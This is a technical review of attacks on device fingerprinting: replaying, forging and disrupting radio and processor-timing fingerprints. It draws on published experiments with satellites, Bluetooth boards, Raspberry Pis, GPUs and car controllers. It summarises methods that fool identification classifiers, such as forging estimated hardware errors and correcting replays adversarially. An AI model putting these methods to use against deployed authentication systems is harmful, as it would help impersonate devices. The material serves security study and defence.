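A trained classifier gives the same output for the same input. If a group of ten vectors from a Raspberry Pi passed as a certain board on Monday, an exact copy will pass on Tuesday, unless the operator has retrained the classifier or checks something besides the timings. A more accurate classifier makes the attack slightly easier, because it accepts more of the records an attacker might copy.

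The damage depends on where the attacker steals the fingerprint. Someone who has broken into one board can copy only that board's records, but can go on collecting them. Someone listening on the network can copy any records sent over it while they listen. The server is the worst place for a theft because it may hold the enrolment records of the whole fleet. Classifiers are trained on these records and usually recognise training data at least as well as new data, so copies of them would be particularly likely to be accepted.

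A server can at least refuse exact repeats, because a group of ten vectors contains 2,150 timings and two genuine groups will practically never agree on all of them. But this check misses any record that the attacker took from the board before the server received it. An attacker could also get around the check by changing a few numbers, though the copy then starts to become a forgery.

A stolen record is much less useful if the verifier does the measuring. Danev considered this case for electronic passports, whose chips answer a reader by radio. The passport would store its chip's fingerprint, signed by the issuing authority, and a border officer's reader would measure the chip and compare the result with the stored fingerprint. The signature prevents a forger from substituting another fingerprint, but it doesn't prevent anyone from reading the stored one, so Danev also calls for access protection.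 A thief who has read it still needs a chip that produces those measurements in the officer's reader. Danev thought that building such a chip would be very hard, and that searching many chips of the same model for a close match was more realistic.

Danev tried to extract passports' fingerprints from about a metre away, but the error rate was around 50%, no better than guessing. A thief would therefore need to have the passport in hand for a while to copy its fingerprint.

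### Why radio replay seemed unlikely to work

Suppose an attacker records a transmission from device k and sends it again. In the notation used earlier, the attacker's recording is

r(t) = Rₐ( h₁(τ, t) ∗ Fₖ(x(t)) ) + n₁(t)

Rₐ is the distortion from the attacker's receiver, and h₁ is the path from the target to the attacker. When the attacker transmits this recording, r replaces xₐ in the earlier formula for an attack over the air. The signal still contains the target's distortion Fₖ, but two more sets of hardware imperfections are layered over it, and the signal has travelled along two paths instead of one.

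For this reason, many researchers saw fingerprinting as a remedy for replay. *DeepWiFi* (2019), for example, describes a Wi-Fi design that uses fingerprinting to catch a software-defined radio (one whose signals are controlled by a program) replaying somebody else's transmissions. In *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that each step of the attacker's chain introduces errors, which later steps can amplify. However, they also note that an imperfect copy is enough if it reliably falls within the range the receiver accepts.

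The argument against replay therefore assumes that the attacker's equipment distorts the signal by more than the receiver tolerates, and that the receiver's decision depends on such distortions. Experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Tests of the attacker's equipment

*Attacks on Physical-layer Identification* (Danev, Luecken and colleagues, 2010) reports the best-documented early tests, which Danev's thesis describes in detail. The researchers replayed signals against two kinds of fingerprint, one based on modulation and the other on transients. Modulation-based features are errors in the part of the signal that carries data, such as small offsets in frequency and phase. Transient-based features come from the brief moment when a transmitter switches on.

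Replay worked very well against modulation-based features. The researchers recorded 20 packets from one device and sent each twice from a high-end laboratory signal generator. The similarity scores of the 40 copies overlapped with those of genuine packets, so no threshold would have separated them cleanly. Conditions favoured the attacker, whose antenna was only 30 centimetres from the receiver's.

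In a test of transient-based features, copies of signals from three sensor nodes closely matched the originals when sent through a cable, but the system recognised them as impostors when they were sent over the air. Danev attributed the failure to the radio path, which had become part of the fingerprint. A copy sent from another position takes a different path and no longer matches. Danev expected that an attacker transmitting from the genuine device's position could still succeed.

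With this protection, the system also stops recognising the genuine device when somebody moves it. Danev concluded that the less a fingerprint depends on location, the easier it is to impersonate from anywhere. Much of the research on radio fingerprinting is meant to remove this dependence, and may therefore be making replay easier.

In *Towards a Framework for Evaluating the Security of Physical-Layer Identification Systems*, Gerdes, Mina and Daniels (2012) collected false-accept rates from the 2010 tests and from a 2009 study by Edman and Yener, which attacked the same modulation-based system. These rates measure the share of an attacker's signals that the system accepts. Edman and Yener's replays achieved 55%. For the 2010 study, Gerdes and colleagues give 98% for signals constructed to show the target's features, and describe its replays as similarly successful. They attribute the gap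 between the studies partly to hardware, since Edman and Yener used the same inexpensive model of software-defined radio for both the attacker and the verifier.

Gerdes and colleagues also simulated how good a signal generator would have to be to defeat their own identification system. They found that the generator could have a substantially lower sampling rate and resolution than the equipment that checked its signals. The simulation gave the attacker a perfect recording and a lossless path, so it shows the best an attacker could hope for. Still, an attacker may not need equipment as good as the verifier's.

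Rehman, Sowerby and Coghill (2013), in *Analysis of impersonation attacks on systems using RF fingerprinting and low-end receivers*, tested replay attacks when the verifier's equipment is also cheap. They took seven software-defined radios of the same model and had one replay the signals of the others. The outcome depended on the receiver. Transmitter 7 passed as transmitter 1 at receiver 4 but failed at receiver 5. With transmitter 3 as the attacker, replay succeeded against two transmitters at receivers 1 and 2 but failed at the other receivers. Rehman and colleagues explain that a cheap receiver's flaws become part of every fingerprint it records, and an attacker doesn't know those flaws.

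That is plausible, but some receivers may have resisted the copy simply because they were bad at recognising transmitter 1, whether real or copied. Receiver 4, which accepted the copy, was also the best at recognising the real transmitter. It did so 94% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, compared with 30% to 80% for the other receivers. Rehman and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the false-accept rate exceeded 50%. An attack that worked four times out of ten would count as a failure, although on many systems the attacker could just try again.

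The strongest evidence that a replaying radio leaves a mark on the signal comes from a satellite experiment. In *Watch This Space*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2023) recorded messages from the 66 satellites of the Iridium telephone network and replayed them into their receiver through a cable. Their neural network measures the distance between a new message and known messages from the same transmitter (32 in this case), and accepts the new message if the average distance is below a threshold. The table shows how the results change with the threshold.

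| Genuine messages accepted | Replayed messages accepted |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97.8% |
| 99.0% | 81.8% |
| 95.0% | 30.7% |
| 90.0% | 15.0% |
| 67.2% | 1.0% |

Smailes and colleagues regard the 90% setting as good enough for real use, especially if the receiver averages its results over a session. Averaging helps less if the attacker can find out which recordings pass and send only those. At the 99% setting, which an operator who wants fewer false alarms might prefer, the check lets through most replays.

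The same network was much worse at telling one satellite from another. The chance that a genuine message scored better than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.946 for replays, but only 0.698 for messages from other satellites, in a test with 16 known messages instead of 32. The network evidently detected something that sets the attacker's radio apart from satellites in general. But in Rehman's test, the attacker's radio was the same model as the genuine ones, which left much less to detect. A real sensor network probably falls between these two cases, because the attacker would need a programmable radio while the sensors use ordinary Wi-Fi or Bluetooth chips.

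Smailes and colleagues aim to exclude attackers with cheap radios, some of which cost only a few hundred dollars. They accept that an attacker with the kind of generator used in the 2010 tests would defeat their system, and mention a quote of about $125,000 for one.

### A network that learned more than the hardware

A newer study, *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), casts doubt on the second assumption, that the receiver's decision depends on the hardware. Its laboratory test used six software-defined radios of the same model. Four were enrolled transmitters, one was the attacker, and one was the receiver. The classifier was a convolutional network that took the raw signal as input. While the receiver collected its training data, the attacker recorded the same transmissions about two metres from the receiver. The attacker knew nothing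 about the classifier.

The network reached 99.95% accuracy in training. In the replay test, it accepted the attacker's signals as some enrolled device in 95.96% of cases.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the network on transmitters that all sent the same frame repeatedly. The attacker then sent this frame from their own radio, without copying any device's signal, and the network attributed 98.06% of the transmissions to device 4. When the attacker sent frames with random contents instead, the network attributed at most 48.03% to any one device.

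The researchers conclude that the network had learned the surroundings and the signal pattern along with the hardware. Because the receiver stays in one place, signals from all over the room reach it by way of the same few walls and objects, and even an unfamiliar transmitter's signal carries traces of them. If that transmitter also sends the familiar frame, only its hardware is new, and that wasn't enough to change the network's output. This fits Han's finding that data from a single recording session cannot separate the effects of a device from those of the session.

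The evidence is stronger for the signal pattern than for the surroundings as a source of the attacker's advantage. Changing the frame had a large effect, but the researchers didn't move the receiver to another room to see whether the advantage disappeared. They did rule out one simple explanation, that the network confused devices whose signals had travelled along similar paths, because the correlations between the paths were low.

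One defense is to reject any signal that the network classifies with low confidence. The researchers tried a threshold of 0.95 on the highest probability, but most of the attacker's own transmissions still passed. The rejection rates for the two kinds of frame were 5.13% and 21.19%. The paper's table and text differ on which rate belongs to which kind, but at least 78% of each kind passed. For replayed signals, the researchers report only that the rejection rate was low.

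The formula for the probabilities explains why this repair is weak. The ratio of two devices' probabilities is

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

so only the differences between the scores matter. With four devices, a score that leads each of the other three by about 4.04 gives a probability of 0.95, however little the signal resembles any of them. The threshold rejects signals that could belong to either of two enrolled devices. A stranger's signal that looks slightly like device 4 and nothing like the rest passes easily. Smailes and colleagues chose a distance measure over an ordinary classifier partly for this reason.

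The headline figure of 95.96% calls for considerable caution. The network in that test had four outputs and no way to reject a signal, so it assigned every signal to an enrolled device. If every such assignment counts as a success, the attack would have succeeded 100% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain the missing 4%. It also describes the attack data as the attacker's own recordings and doesn't say that they were retransmitted and captured at the receiver. If the recordings went straight into the classifier, this was direct injection and didn't involve the attacker's transmitter, which was supposed to reveal the replay. The second experiment is more convincing in this respect because the attacker's radio did transmit.

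The test was also very small, with one room, one receiver, one attacker and one model of radio, so it doesn't show what success rate an operator could expect elsewhere. It is still a good reason to test any network trained on raw signals against unfamiliar radios and replayed signals before relying on it.

### What encryption, restricted access and freshness checks prevent

The table shows which kinds of copying each safeguard works against. "Fresh challenge" means challenge and response, in which the verifier sends a new random request and the answer has to fit that request.

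| What the attacker has | Encryption | Restricted access | Fresh challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timings read from the network | Prevents the copying | No effect | Makes old timings useless if it changes the measurement |
| Timings taken from the board or server | No effect | Prevents the copying | Same as above |
| Recorded radio signal | No effect | No effect on anyone within range | Makes an old recording useless if it changes the part that the receiver fingerprints |
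| Live connection to the genuine device | No effect | Helps only if the attacker must get into the device | No effect |

Encryption hides a message's contents and a digital signature shows that nobody has altered them, but an attacker can replay a message without reading or altering it. Smailes and colleagues give the example of satellite navigation, where an attacker can shift a receiver's calculated position by delaying genuine signals. In *IriSig-Spoof*, a set of satellite recordings for testing identification systems, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise call cryptographic authentication essential but warn that it does not necessarily detect replayed messages.

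The usual remedy is to include a counter or a fresh random number in each signed message, so that the receiver can detect a replayed one. This works as long as the attacker doesn't have the key, but an intruder with a copy of the storage card has it and could sign a new message containing old timings.

To stop this, the challenge has to change the measurement itself. For example, the server could choose at random which operations the board times and with which inputs. Old timings of other operations would then be the wrong answer. The Raspberry Pi program always makes the same measurements, so it would need a redesign, and enrolment would have to cover many more measurements. An attacker with a large enough collection of old records might still be able to answer some requests.

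The same principle applies to radio. *FID* (2019), a paper on identifying transmitters from arbitrary data, warns that systems are vulnerable to replay if they always fingerprint the same segment of the signal, such as the switch-on transient or the fixed preamble at the start of each packet. Asking for new contents later in the packet doesn't help such a system, because it never examines them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest randomly choosing new pilots, the known symbols a receiver uses to calibrate itself, each time. They propose this as a design principle and report no experiment.

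A challenge also works only if the transmitter can respond to it, whereas ordinary radio fingerprinting needs no change to the device. Iridium satellites broadcast the messages used in these tests to everyone, and a ground station can't request different ones. Varying the message may also reduce accuracy. In the four-transmitter study, the network stayed accurate at other times and places only when every transmitter sent the same frame each time, which is the easiest kind of signal to replay.

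Even a perfect freshness check doesn't stop a relay, in which the attacker passes the challenge to the genuine device and immediately returns its answer. Danev demonstrated relays on cars that unlock when the key is nearby. The car accepts the answer because it is fresh and comes from the right key, even though the key isn't nearby. Danev proposed radio fingerprinting as a defence, since the relay's own radio should leave a mark on the signal, but the replay tests show that good equipment can make this mark very faint.

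A relay also adds delay, so a verifier can reject answers that arrive too late. This works only if genuine answers take a short, predictable time. On the Raspberry Pi system, a measurement takes minutes, so a relay's delay would go unnoticed.

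## Can an attacker construct another device's fingerprint?

A forger works out which properties distinguish the target device from others and produces new data with those properties, rather than replaying data that the target produced. A forged radio packet can therefore carry a message that the target never sent.

Forgery can therefore defeat some defences against replay. A receiver can block an old recording by requiring new contents in the part of the packet it fingerprints, but this doesn't stop a forger who can add the target device's imperfections to any contents. The forger still can't sign a message without the key.

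### How close a forgery has to be

As with replay, the received signal only has to fall within the range that the receiver accepts for the target, so the forger doesn't have to rebuild the genuine transmitter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore define a successful forgery by what the receiver observes.

Suppose the receiver checks a single property, such as the error in the carrier frequency, and its true value for the target is θ. The attacker estimates θ with an error ε₁, the attacker's transmitter adds ε₂, and the radio path and the receiver add ε₃. The receiver then observes roughly

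θ + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

and accepts the signal if the three errors together are smaller than its tolerance. If the forger's total error is within the normal variation of the genuine device's own measurements, no threshold can exclude the forgery without also rejecting the genuine device.

The argument that forgery is hard starts with these errors. In practice they don't simply add up, because the attacker's hardware can also change a small mistake in the estimate. The forger must match several properties of a real fingerprint at once. If the receiver also checks the radio path, the forger has to reproduce that too, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be much harder.

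The opposing case is that a useful fingerprint has to stay the same across days and places, so an attacker can learn it at another time and place. It may also depend on only a few physical quantities. In the 2010 tests with an expensive signal generator, constructed signals had a false-accept rate of 98%. Those tests did not show how well forgery works for someone with ordinary equipment who has never seen the victim's classifier.

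### Forging Bluetooth signals for an unseen classifier

Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested this on 31 small Bluetooth boards of the same model. They used one software-defined radio as the victim's receiver and another as the attacker's. The victim's classifier learned from signals sent through a cable. The attacker recorded the boards separately.

The attacker used a neural network to estimate eight hardware errors together from these recordings. Four are errors in the carrier's frequency, the carrier's phase, the shape of the transmitted pulses, and how far the frequency swings between a one and a zero. The other four are offsets and imbalances between the two components from which a radio builds its signal. Nobody knew the true values, so Albousayri and Hamdaoui judged the estimates by whether a signal rebuilt from them matched the recorded one. The attacker could then generate a signal with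 any contents and the target's estimated errors.

They tested two versions of the method. The basic version uses only the estimates. The refined version also adjusts the signal with a surrogate model.

With 12 enrolled boards and direct injection, the classifier assigned more than 97% of the forged signals from both versions to the intended board, compared with 8.3% expected from random guessing. The result was about the same for all three access classes, including the one in which the attacker has neither the victim's receiver nor its classifier. Albousayri and Hamdaoui trained seven victim classifiers and seven surrogates and tested all 49 combinations to check that the result didn't depend on one favorable pairing.

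The forgeries carried over to an unseen classifier because the basic version copies physical properties of the board instead of targeting a classifier. A classifier that recognises the board reliably has to use some of the board's physical properties. Estimates of two of the errors across 12 boards differed between boards but stayed similar across receivers, frequency channels, and cable and radio links. The design of the victim's classifier also made little difference to the refined version, which did about equally well against five convolutional networks and a transformer, and somewhat worse against a recurrent network.

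In another test relevant to the freshness checks, the attacker estimated the errors from the start of each frame, while the victim's classifier used only the rest. Average success fell by only between 8.5% and 13.7%. Fingerprinting a part of the signal that the attacker hasn't studied would therefore be a weak defence against forgery, even though it can defeat a fixed recording.

The attacker and victim were not completely separate, because their receivers were the same model of radio. A cheaper or very different receiver might distort the signals in ways that the attacker's radio doesn't. The boards had also warmed up for six minutes before each recording, which makes their errors steadier than just after switching on. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that an attacker can forge a radio fingerprint without access to the classifier. It also fills a gap, since the survey by Feng and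 Sehatbakhsh rated Bluetooth fingerprinting among the fields that rarely or never considered spoofing.

### More enrolled devices

The success rate fell steadily as Albousayri and Hamdaoui enrolled more boards, to between 39.6% and 50.3% with all 31. That is still 12 to 16 times the rate of guessing, but a forger who needs to be accepted as one particular board would fail about half the time or more.

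The likely reason is that a larger fleet is more likely to contain boards with very similar errors. Three of the 12 boards in the comparison above already had overlapping errors. When two boards are this similar, a small mistake in forging one can make the classifier identify the forgery as the other. The similarity also makes genuine boards harder to recognise, as earlier research on radio fingerprinting had found. Attack success rates therefore need to be reported alongside the recognition rate for genuine signals. An attack success rate of 50% would be low if the classifier recognised 99% of genuine signals, but alarmingly high if it recognised 55%.

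An operator shouldn't treat a large fleet as protection. Albousayri and Hamdaoui conclude that an attacker who only needs to pass as some valid device could easily succeed. That may well be true, but their experiment can't show it because their closed-set classifiers couldn't reject any signal.

Fleet size might also matter much less for verification. If the system compares a signal only with the claimed device's reference, a forgery close enough to that reference will pass whether the operator has 12 boards or 1,200.

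The figure for 31 boards is also based on fewer groups of boards than the others. Albousayri and Hamdaoui describe testing 30 different random groups at each fleet size, but only one group of 31 can be drawn from 31 boards, so the result can't show how much success would vary with a different set of 31.

### Sending the forgery over the air

The attacker transmitted the forged signals to the victim's receiver over four links: a cable, a clear path of 1.5 metres, the same distance with a metal reflector in the way, and 7 metres in a room with many echoes. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 38 decibels with the cable to between 9 and 13 at 7 metres, and attack success fell with it.

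Part of the loss came from errors that the equipment added to the signal. Albousayri and Hamdaoui measured these errors and corrected for them in advance, which raised success by up to 20% and brought it close to the direct-injection results. However, they list the victim's receiver as one source of the errors and don't explain how an attacker without access to it would measure the receiver's share of them. For that attacker, the lower, uncorrected results are a safer guide.

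The input format of the victim's classifier affected the attacks' success more than its architecture did. Attacks worked best when the classifier used the raw signal and worst when it used the phase derivative, the rate at which the signal's phase changes from one sample to the next. This was true for both direct injection and transmitted signals. The phase derivative also gave the best accuracy on genuine devices in new locations and on new channels, so in this experiment the operator didn't have to trade accuracy for security.

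It is less clear why the phase derivative resisted the attack. It is supposed to preserve hardware errors while suppressing disturbances from the radio path, which should help an attacker who copies those errors. Perhaps a classifier that uses it picks up hardware details that the eight estimates leave out. If so, an attacker who estimated more quantities could succeed more often. The attacker's surrogate also used the raw signal, so the refined attacks never adapted to the phase derivative. The phase derivative is a promising choice for an operator, but it still needs testing against an attacker who knows it is being used.

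### A helper who knows the classifier

*Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with a helper, whose receiver is placed somewhere else and picks up both the target and the attacker. The helper runs the same classifier as the victim and reports how far the attacker's signal still is from the target's. The attacker uses this feedback to train a network that generates forged signals. Neither needs to know the path to the victim's receiver, but the helper must know the victim's classifier completely.

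Xu and colleagues ran their study entirely in simulation, with ten legitimate transmitters that differed only in the imbalance between their two signal components. They report success above 95% under a range of conditions. Without a direct path between attacker and receiver, however, success fell to 0.2% in one simulated office and 12.4% in a simulated vehicle setting, though it stayed at about 97% in another office.

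The choice of fingerprint helps to explain these differences. The victim uses the logarithm of the signal's power at each frequency, minus its average over all frequencies, to remove the effect of the radio path. If F(ω) is the spectrum of the transmitted signal, including the hardware distortion, and H(ω) is the effect of the path, the result is

C(ω) = 2( log|F(ω)| − mean log|F| ) + 2( log|H(ω)| − mean log|H| )

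The derivation by Xu and colleagues keeps only the first bracket, assuming that the path stays constant during the short piece of signal used for the fingerprint. But the second bracket disappears only if the path weakens all frequencies equally, which is roughly the case when a direct signal dominates. When the signal arrives only as echoes, some frequencies partly cancel and others don't, so the helper and the victim see different fingerprints. The genuine devices' fingerprints would change too, so the very low success rates may partly reflect a classifier that no longer recognised any device.

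When both the helper and the victim used the raw signal, the attack did little better than chance, because the path changed the signal too much for the helper's feedback to be useful. The attack relies on the victim's fingerprint looking the same from everywhere. Danev had also found this kind of fingerprint easier to impersonate by replay.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui retested this attack on their Bluetooth boards. It worked very well with full access to the victim's receiver and classifier but failed badly with less, which fits the original assumption of a helper who knows the classifier. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to the older attack, though, because the classifiers in the retest used the raw signal, which Xu and colleagues hadn't designed the attack for. The retest therefore confirms that the attack depends on access, but is weaker evidence of how well it would work against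 the fingerprint it was made for.

### Removing the attacker's own marks

In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked the satellite identification system described earlier, which they had built. Their attacker starts with a recorded message header and alters it before transmission to cancel the marks that the attacker's own radio will add. This is partly replay and partly forgery, because the target's properties come from the recording but the correction is new.

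The attack used two networks trained against each other: a generator that altered the messages and a discriminator trained to distinguish them from genuine ones. During training, every altered message passed through real radios, and in two of the three set-ups it also passed through a device that imitates the path between a satellite and the ground. The table gives the original identification system's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equal. A rate of 50% would mean that the system did no better than chance.

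| Path | Plain replay | Replay with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Rural, with line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Dense city, without line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The correction helped most in the rural setting. Plain replay over the cable already worked so well that it left little to correct, and in the city the echoes overwhelmed the correction. Smailes and colleagues also swapped in other radios of the same model without retraining and got almost identical results, so an attacker might be able to prepare the correction on one radio and use it on another. These error rates come from comparing single pairs of messages, and the system does better when it compares each message with several known ones.

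The discriminator turned out to be useful for defence. Its equal error rate was 0.4% on messages replayed through either the radios used in training or other radios of the same model. On the older set of replayed messages, which came from a model of radio not used in training, the rate was 15.9% with 16 known messages for comparison, while the original system's rate on the same test was 7.7%.

So the discriminator had mostly learned to recognise one kind of attacking radio. It would help against attackers who use that kind, but an operator can't count on that. Smailes and colleagues recommend training it on several models of radio before using it in the field. The 0.4% figures are for plain replays and don't measure how well the discriminator detects the generator's corrected messages. Training requires genuine messages from only one transmitter, so the method could protect a single satellite,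 unlike a classifier that compares many devices.

### Can public clock frequencies reveal a processor's fingerprint?

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues base the threat of forged processor timings partly on the public clock frequencies of the Raspberry Pi's components. In the formula for two clocks, however, these frequencies give only the ratio f₁ / f₂, and no data sheet lists the difference e₁ − e₂ for an individual board. An attacker could still use the public figures as a starting point for trial and error. *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting* (2020) describes research that found clock errors clustered close to zero and weren't completely stable. Both findings favour the forger, because there are fewer plausible values to try and the verifier has to tolerate some drift.

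Whether the search is practical depends on how many independent quantities the forger has to guess. Suppose the plausible values of each quantity span 40 parts per million and the system tolerates an error of one part per million in either direction. Twenty guesses then cover one quantity, and 20ⁿ guesses cover n of them. At the sixty attempts a day estimated earlier for the Raspberry Pi system, one quantity would take less than a day, two about a week, three more than four months, and four about seven years. A Raspberry Pi vector contains 215 timings, but they come from only four components, so far fewer than 215 are likely to be independent, though we can't infer that number from the classifier's accuracy.

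Even if the search succeeded, the attacker would have only a set of numbers and would still need to insert them into the data before it reached the classifier. Nobody appears to have forged a processor fingerprint without altering the data in this way. *CPU-Auth* repeats an earlier claim that hardware fingerprints are much harder to clone than software ones, but doesn't test it.

Work on graphics processors has the same gap. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, the server sends a fresh challenge each time, and the fingerprint depends on both the challenge and the chip. According to the paper, security also requires that nobody can simulate or predict the chip well enough to compute the right answer in time, even with other chips' answers to the same challenge. The paper leaves attempts to break this condition to future work.

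Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, are more confident. They map how long each processing block of a rented graphics card waits for data, and they argue that a substitute card does not reproduce the enrolled card's map. Their classifier separated two cards perfectly, but the cards were different products, and no one tried to make one imitate the other. The test therefore shows that the system can detect an ordinary substitution, but not that a forger would fail. The certificate also includes cryptographic hashes of the results, which can reveal later changes but can't prove that a graphics card produced the numbers.

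### The nearest demonstration on real hardware

The closest thing to a physical forgery of clock behaviour comes from research on cars. *Cloaking the Clock* (Sagong, Ying and colleagues, 2017) studies the small computers that control functions such as steering and braking. These controllers share a network that doesn't authenticate messages. Some intrusion detectors therefore estimate each controller's clock error from the arrival times of its regular messages and raise an alarm if the error suddenly changes.

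In one experiment, a controller sent messages in another's name. When it kept its own timing, the apparent clock error on the test bench jumped from about −119 to 275 parts per million, which revealed the impersonation. Adjusting the interval between messages to match the target removed this jump, and the adjusted messages passed two different detectors in every trial, both on the bench and on the network of a real, parked car. The controller kept its own crystal and nobody tampered with the detectors' measurements, but the researchers joined the genuine and false recordings afterwards to simulate the moment of takeover.

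The car result is weaker than it looks for the older of the two detectors, because an impostor that didn't adjust its timing at all would also have passed. That detector tolerated a shift of about 1,000 microseconds in either direction for a message sent every tenth of a second, which is about 1%, or 10,000 parts per million. The detector that Sagong and colleagues designed was much stricter. Its tolerated range was about 10 microseconds wide for short attacks and 3 for longer ones, so the impostor had to imitate the timing to pass, and the imitation worked.

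*Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) rated clock errors as difficult to imitate when a web server measures them remotely, but warned that the rating might change because few people had studied imitation attacks over long-distance connections.

The car experiment doesn't apply directly to processor timings. A controller's software determines when it sends a message, so it can set the quantity that the detector measures. Software can't directly control how long a processor takes to do a calculation, and a Raspberry Pi fingerprint combines timings from several components.

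## Can changed operating conditions spoil or shift an identification?

In context manipulation, an attacker changes a device's operating conditions rather than forging data, for example with a heater, a demanding program or a power cut. Weather, wear and power failures change the same conditions by accident, so most of the evidence comes from reliability studies that involved no attacker. This evidence mainly concerns disruption of identification.

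### How conditions affect the measurements

A quartz crystal's frequency depends slightly on its temperature. If the two clocks in the earlier formula use crystals at temperatures T₁ and T₂, the difference that software measures becomes

e₁(T₁) − e₂(T₂)

If both components take their timing from the same crystal, heat changes both errors equally and the change cancels out. This may be why an earlier study by the Raspberry Pi group, *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (2021), found no clear effect of temperature on 25 boards. It compared only the processor and the graphics unit, which are on one chip. In the later system, most of the timings involve the storage card, so the effect of heat may cancel out less completely.

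A radio doesn't have this protection, because the receiver compares the transmitter's carrier with its own oscillator, which is usually at a different temperature. At 2.4 GHz, a change of one part per million in the frequency of the transmitter's crystal moves the carrier by 2,400 hertz. Heat can also alter the filters and the amplifier.

Other programs running on the processor interrupt a measurement and lengthen it. Their load also warms the chip and, on many processors, changes the clock frequency. After a restart, the operating system may distribute programs differently, and a radio's timing circuits may settle into a different state. Supply voltage slightly affects oscillators and amplifiers, and some computers slow down when it drops. Ageing shifts a crystal's frequency over months and years.

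### The Raspberry Pi temperature test

In their 2022 preprint, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar temperatures would disrupt their system. While collecting the data, they had added heatsinks and switched fans on and off, so the boards' temperatures ranged from about 30 °C to over 60 °C. They sorted each board's samples by temperature, trained a new model on the coolest 80% and tested it on the warmest 20%. They also did the reverse, training on the warmest 80% and testing on the coolest 20%. They did not give the model the temperature as an input.

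| Order of samples | Average accuracy | Lowest true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.80 |
| Ascending temperature | 0.962 | 0.64 |
| Descending temperature | 0.939 | 0.67 |

The average barely changed, but in both sorted tests the true positive rate of two boards fell to around 0.65. Even if the model had recognised both boards perfectly before, their drop would lower the average over all 45 boards by only 0.016, and small gains on the other 43 could offset that.

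All 45 boards still passed the acceptance threshold of 0.50, so by the researchers' criterion the disruption failed. But the weakest board's margin shrank from 0.30 to 0.14, and a threshold of 0.70 would have rejected at least two genuine boards.

Sorting old data by temperature is also weaker evidence than attacking a running device. The test temperatures begin where the training temperatures end, so many test samples may be only slightly warmer or cooler than the training data. An attacker with a heater could heat the device well above 60 °C, where the processor may reduce its clock frequency to prevent overheating, or could change the temperature during a measurement.

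The original split kept the samples in time order, so the model was tested on the last part of the collection period. The sets sorted by temperature probably mix samples from the whole 100 days, which makes the test easier in that respect. This could have masked some of the effect of heat, and might explain why the average rose slightly in ascending order.

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues also conclude that restarts and interruptions from other programs would fail as attacks, because their collection method already allowed for them. The data lend some support to the claim about restarts, since each board restarted more than 60 times during collection. But the researchers didn't test deliberate interruptions.

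### A graphics fingerprint after a restart

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) identifies a computer from within a web page by timing its graphics processor. A script has the processor draw a set of points, gives some of its execution units a slow calculation and measures how long the drawing takes. It then repeats this with other units. Small differences in speed between the units make up the fingerprint.

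Temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C had no effect on the results, but restarting the PCs lowered accuracy. A classifier trained on ten identical office PCs was 50.3% accurate after they were restarted, compared with 93.0% in the best test on the same group without a restart. Guessing would give 10%. Some PCs kept a stable fingerprint, while others had a noticeably different one after each restart.

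The chips hadn't changed. In another test, the researchers swapped the processors of two of these PCs, and the classifier then labelled each PC as the one its processor had come from. This is good evidence that the fingerprint depends on the chip. Since a swap requires switching the PCs off, these two were presumably among the more stable ones.

Software updates had a similar effect. A classifier trained on one version of the Chrome browser was about 90% accurate on closely related versions but only about 60% accurate after the next major update. In a separate 24-day test on 21 PCs, with the browser relaunched about every four hours, accuracy stayed above chance but declined slightly in Chrome.

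The temperature result covers a range of only about 11 degrees, and Laor and colleagues don't rule out effects outside it. They also didn't control the supply voltage. Graphics experts who reviewed the work suggested that the fingerprint might come from differences in power consumption or in how chips respond to temperature. If either explanation is right, voltage or higher temperatures could well affect the fingerprint.

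### Radios that are warming up

Radio fingerprints are much more sensitive to heat. Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui (2023), in *On the Impact of the Hardware Warm-Up Time*, recorded 15 Wi-Fi boards just after switching them on and again about 12 minutes later, when their signals had stabilised. A classifier trained on the later recordings correctly identified fewer than 37% of the early ones, and only 17.8% in the worst case. Accuracy also dropped when the signals travelled over a cable, so changes in the radio path can't explain the result.

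When both sets of recordings came from warmed-up boards, accuracy was over 99% if they were made on the same day. If they were made on different days, it was 88% over the air and 96% over a cable. Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui argue that warm-up may account for much of the drop in accuracy between days that other researchers had attributed to the radio path.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) measured device temperature directly in *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy*. Their 12 Bluetooth boards warmed from about 30 to 56 °C after being switched on. The classifier was trained on data from the first three minutes, when the boards reached up to 52 °C, and was also tested on data from the following minutes. The table gives the approximate accuracy that remained once the boards were warmer than in training.

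| Input to the classifier | Same location | Metal obstacle in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 40% | 20% |
| Signal with the carrier's frequency and phase offsets removed | 90% | 60% |
| Signal and the board's temperature | Over 97% | 92% |

Without correction, operating four degrees beyond the training range was enough to make the system unusable. Removing the offsets helped a lot, which suggests that the shift was mainly in the carrier frequency.

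The best method relies on a temperature that the board measures and includes in its message. That is reasonable for reliability, but an attacker who writes the message also chooses the temperature, and the experiment didn't include an attacker.

If the factory gateway fingerprinted its sensors by radio, a short power cut could effectively disrupt identification, because any boards that cooled down would have to warm up again. The gateway could wait for this before checking them, but it would have no fingerprint check until then.

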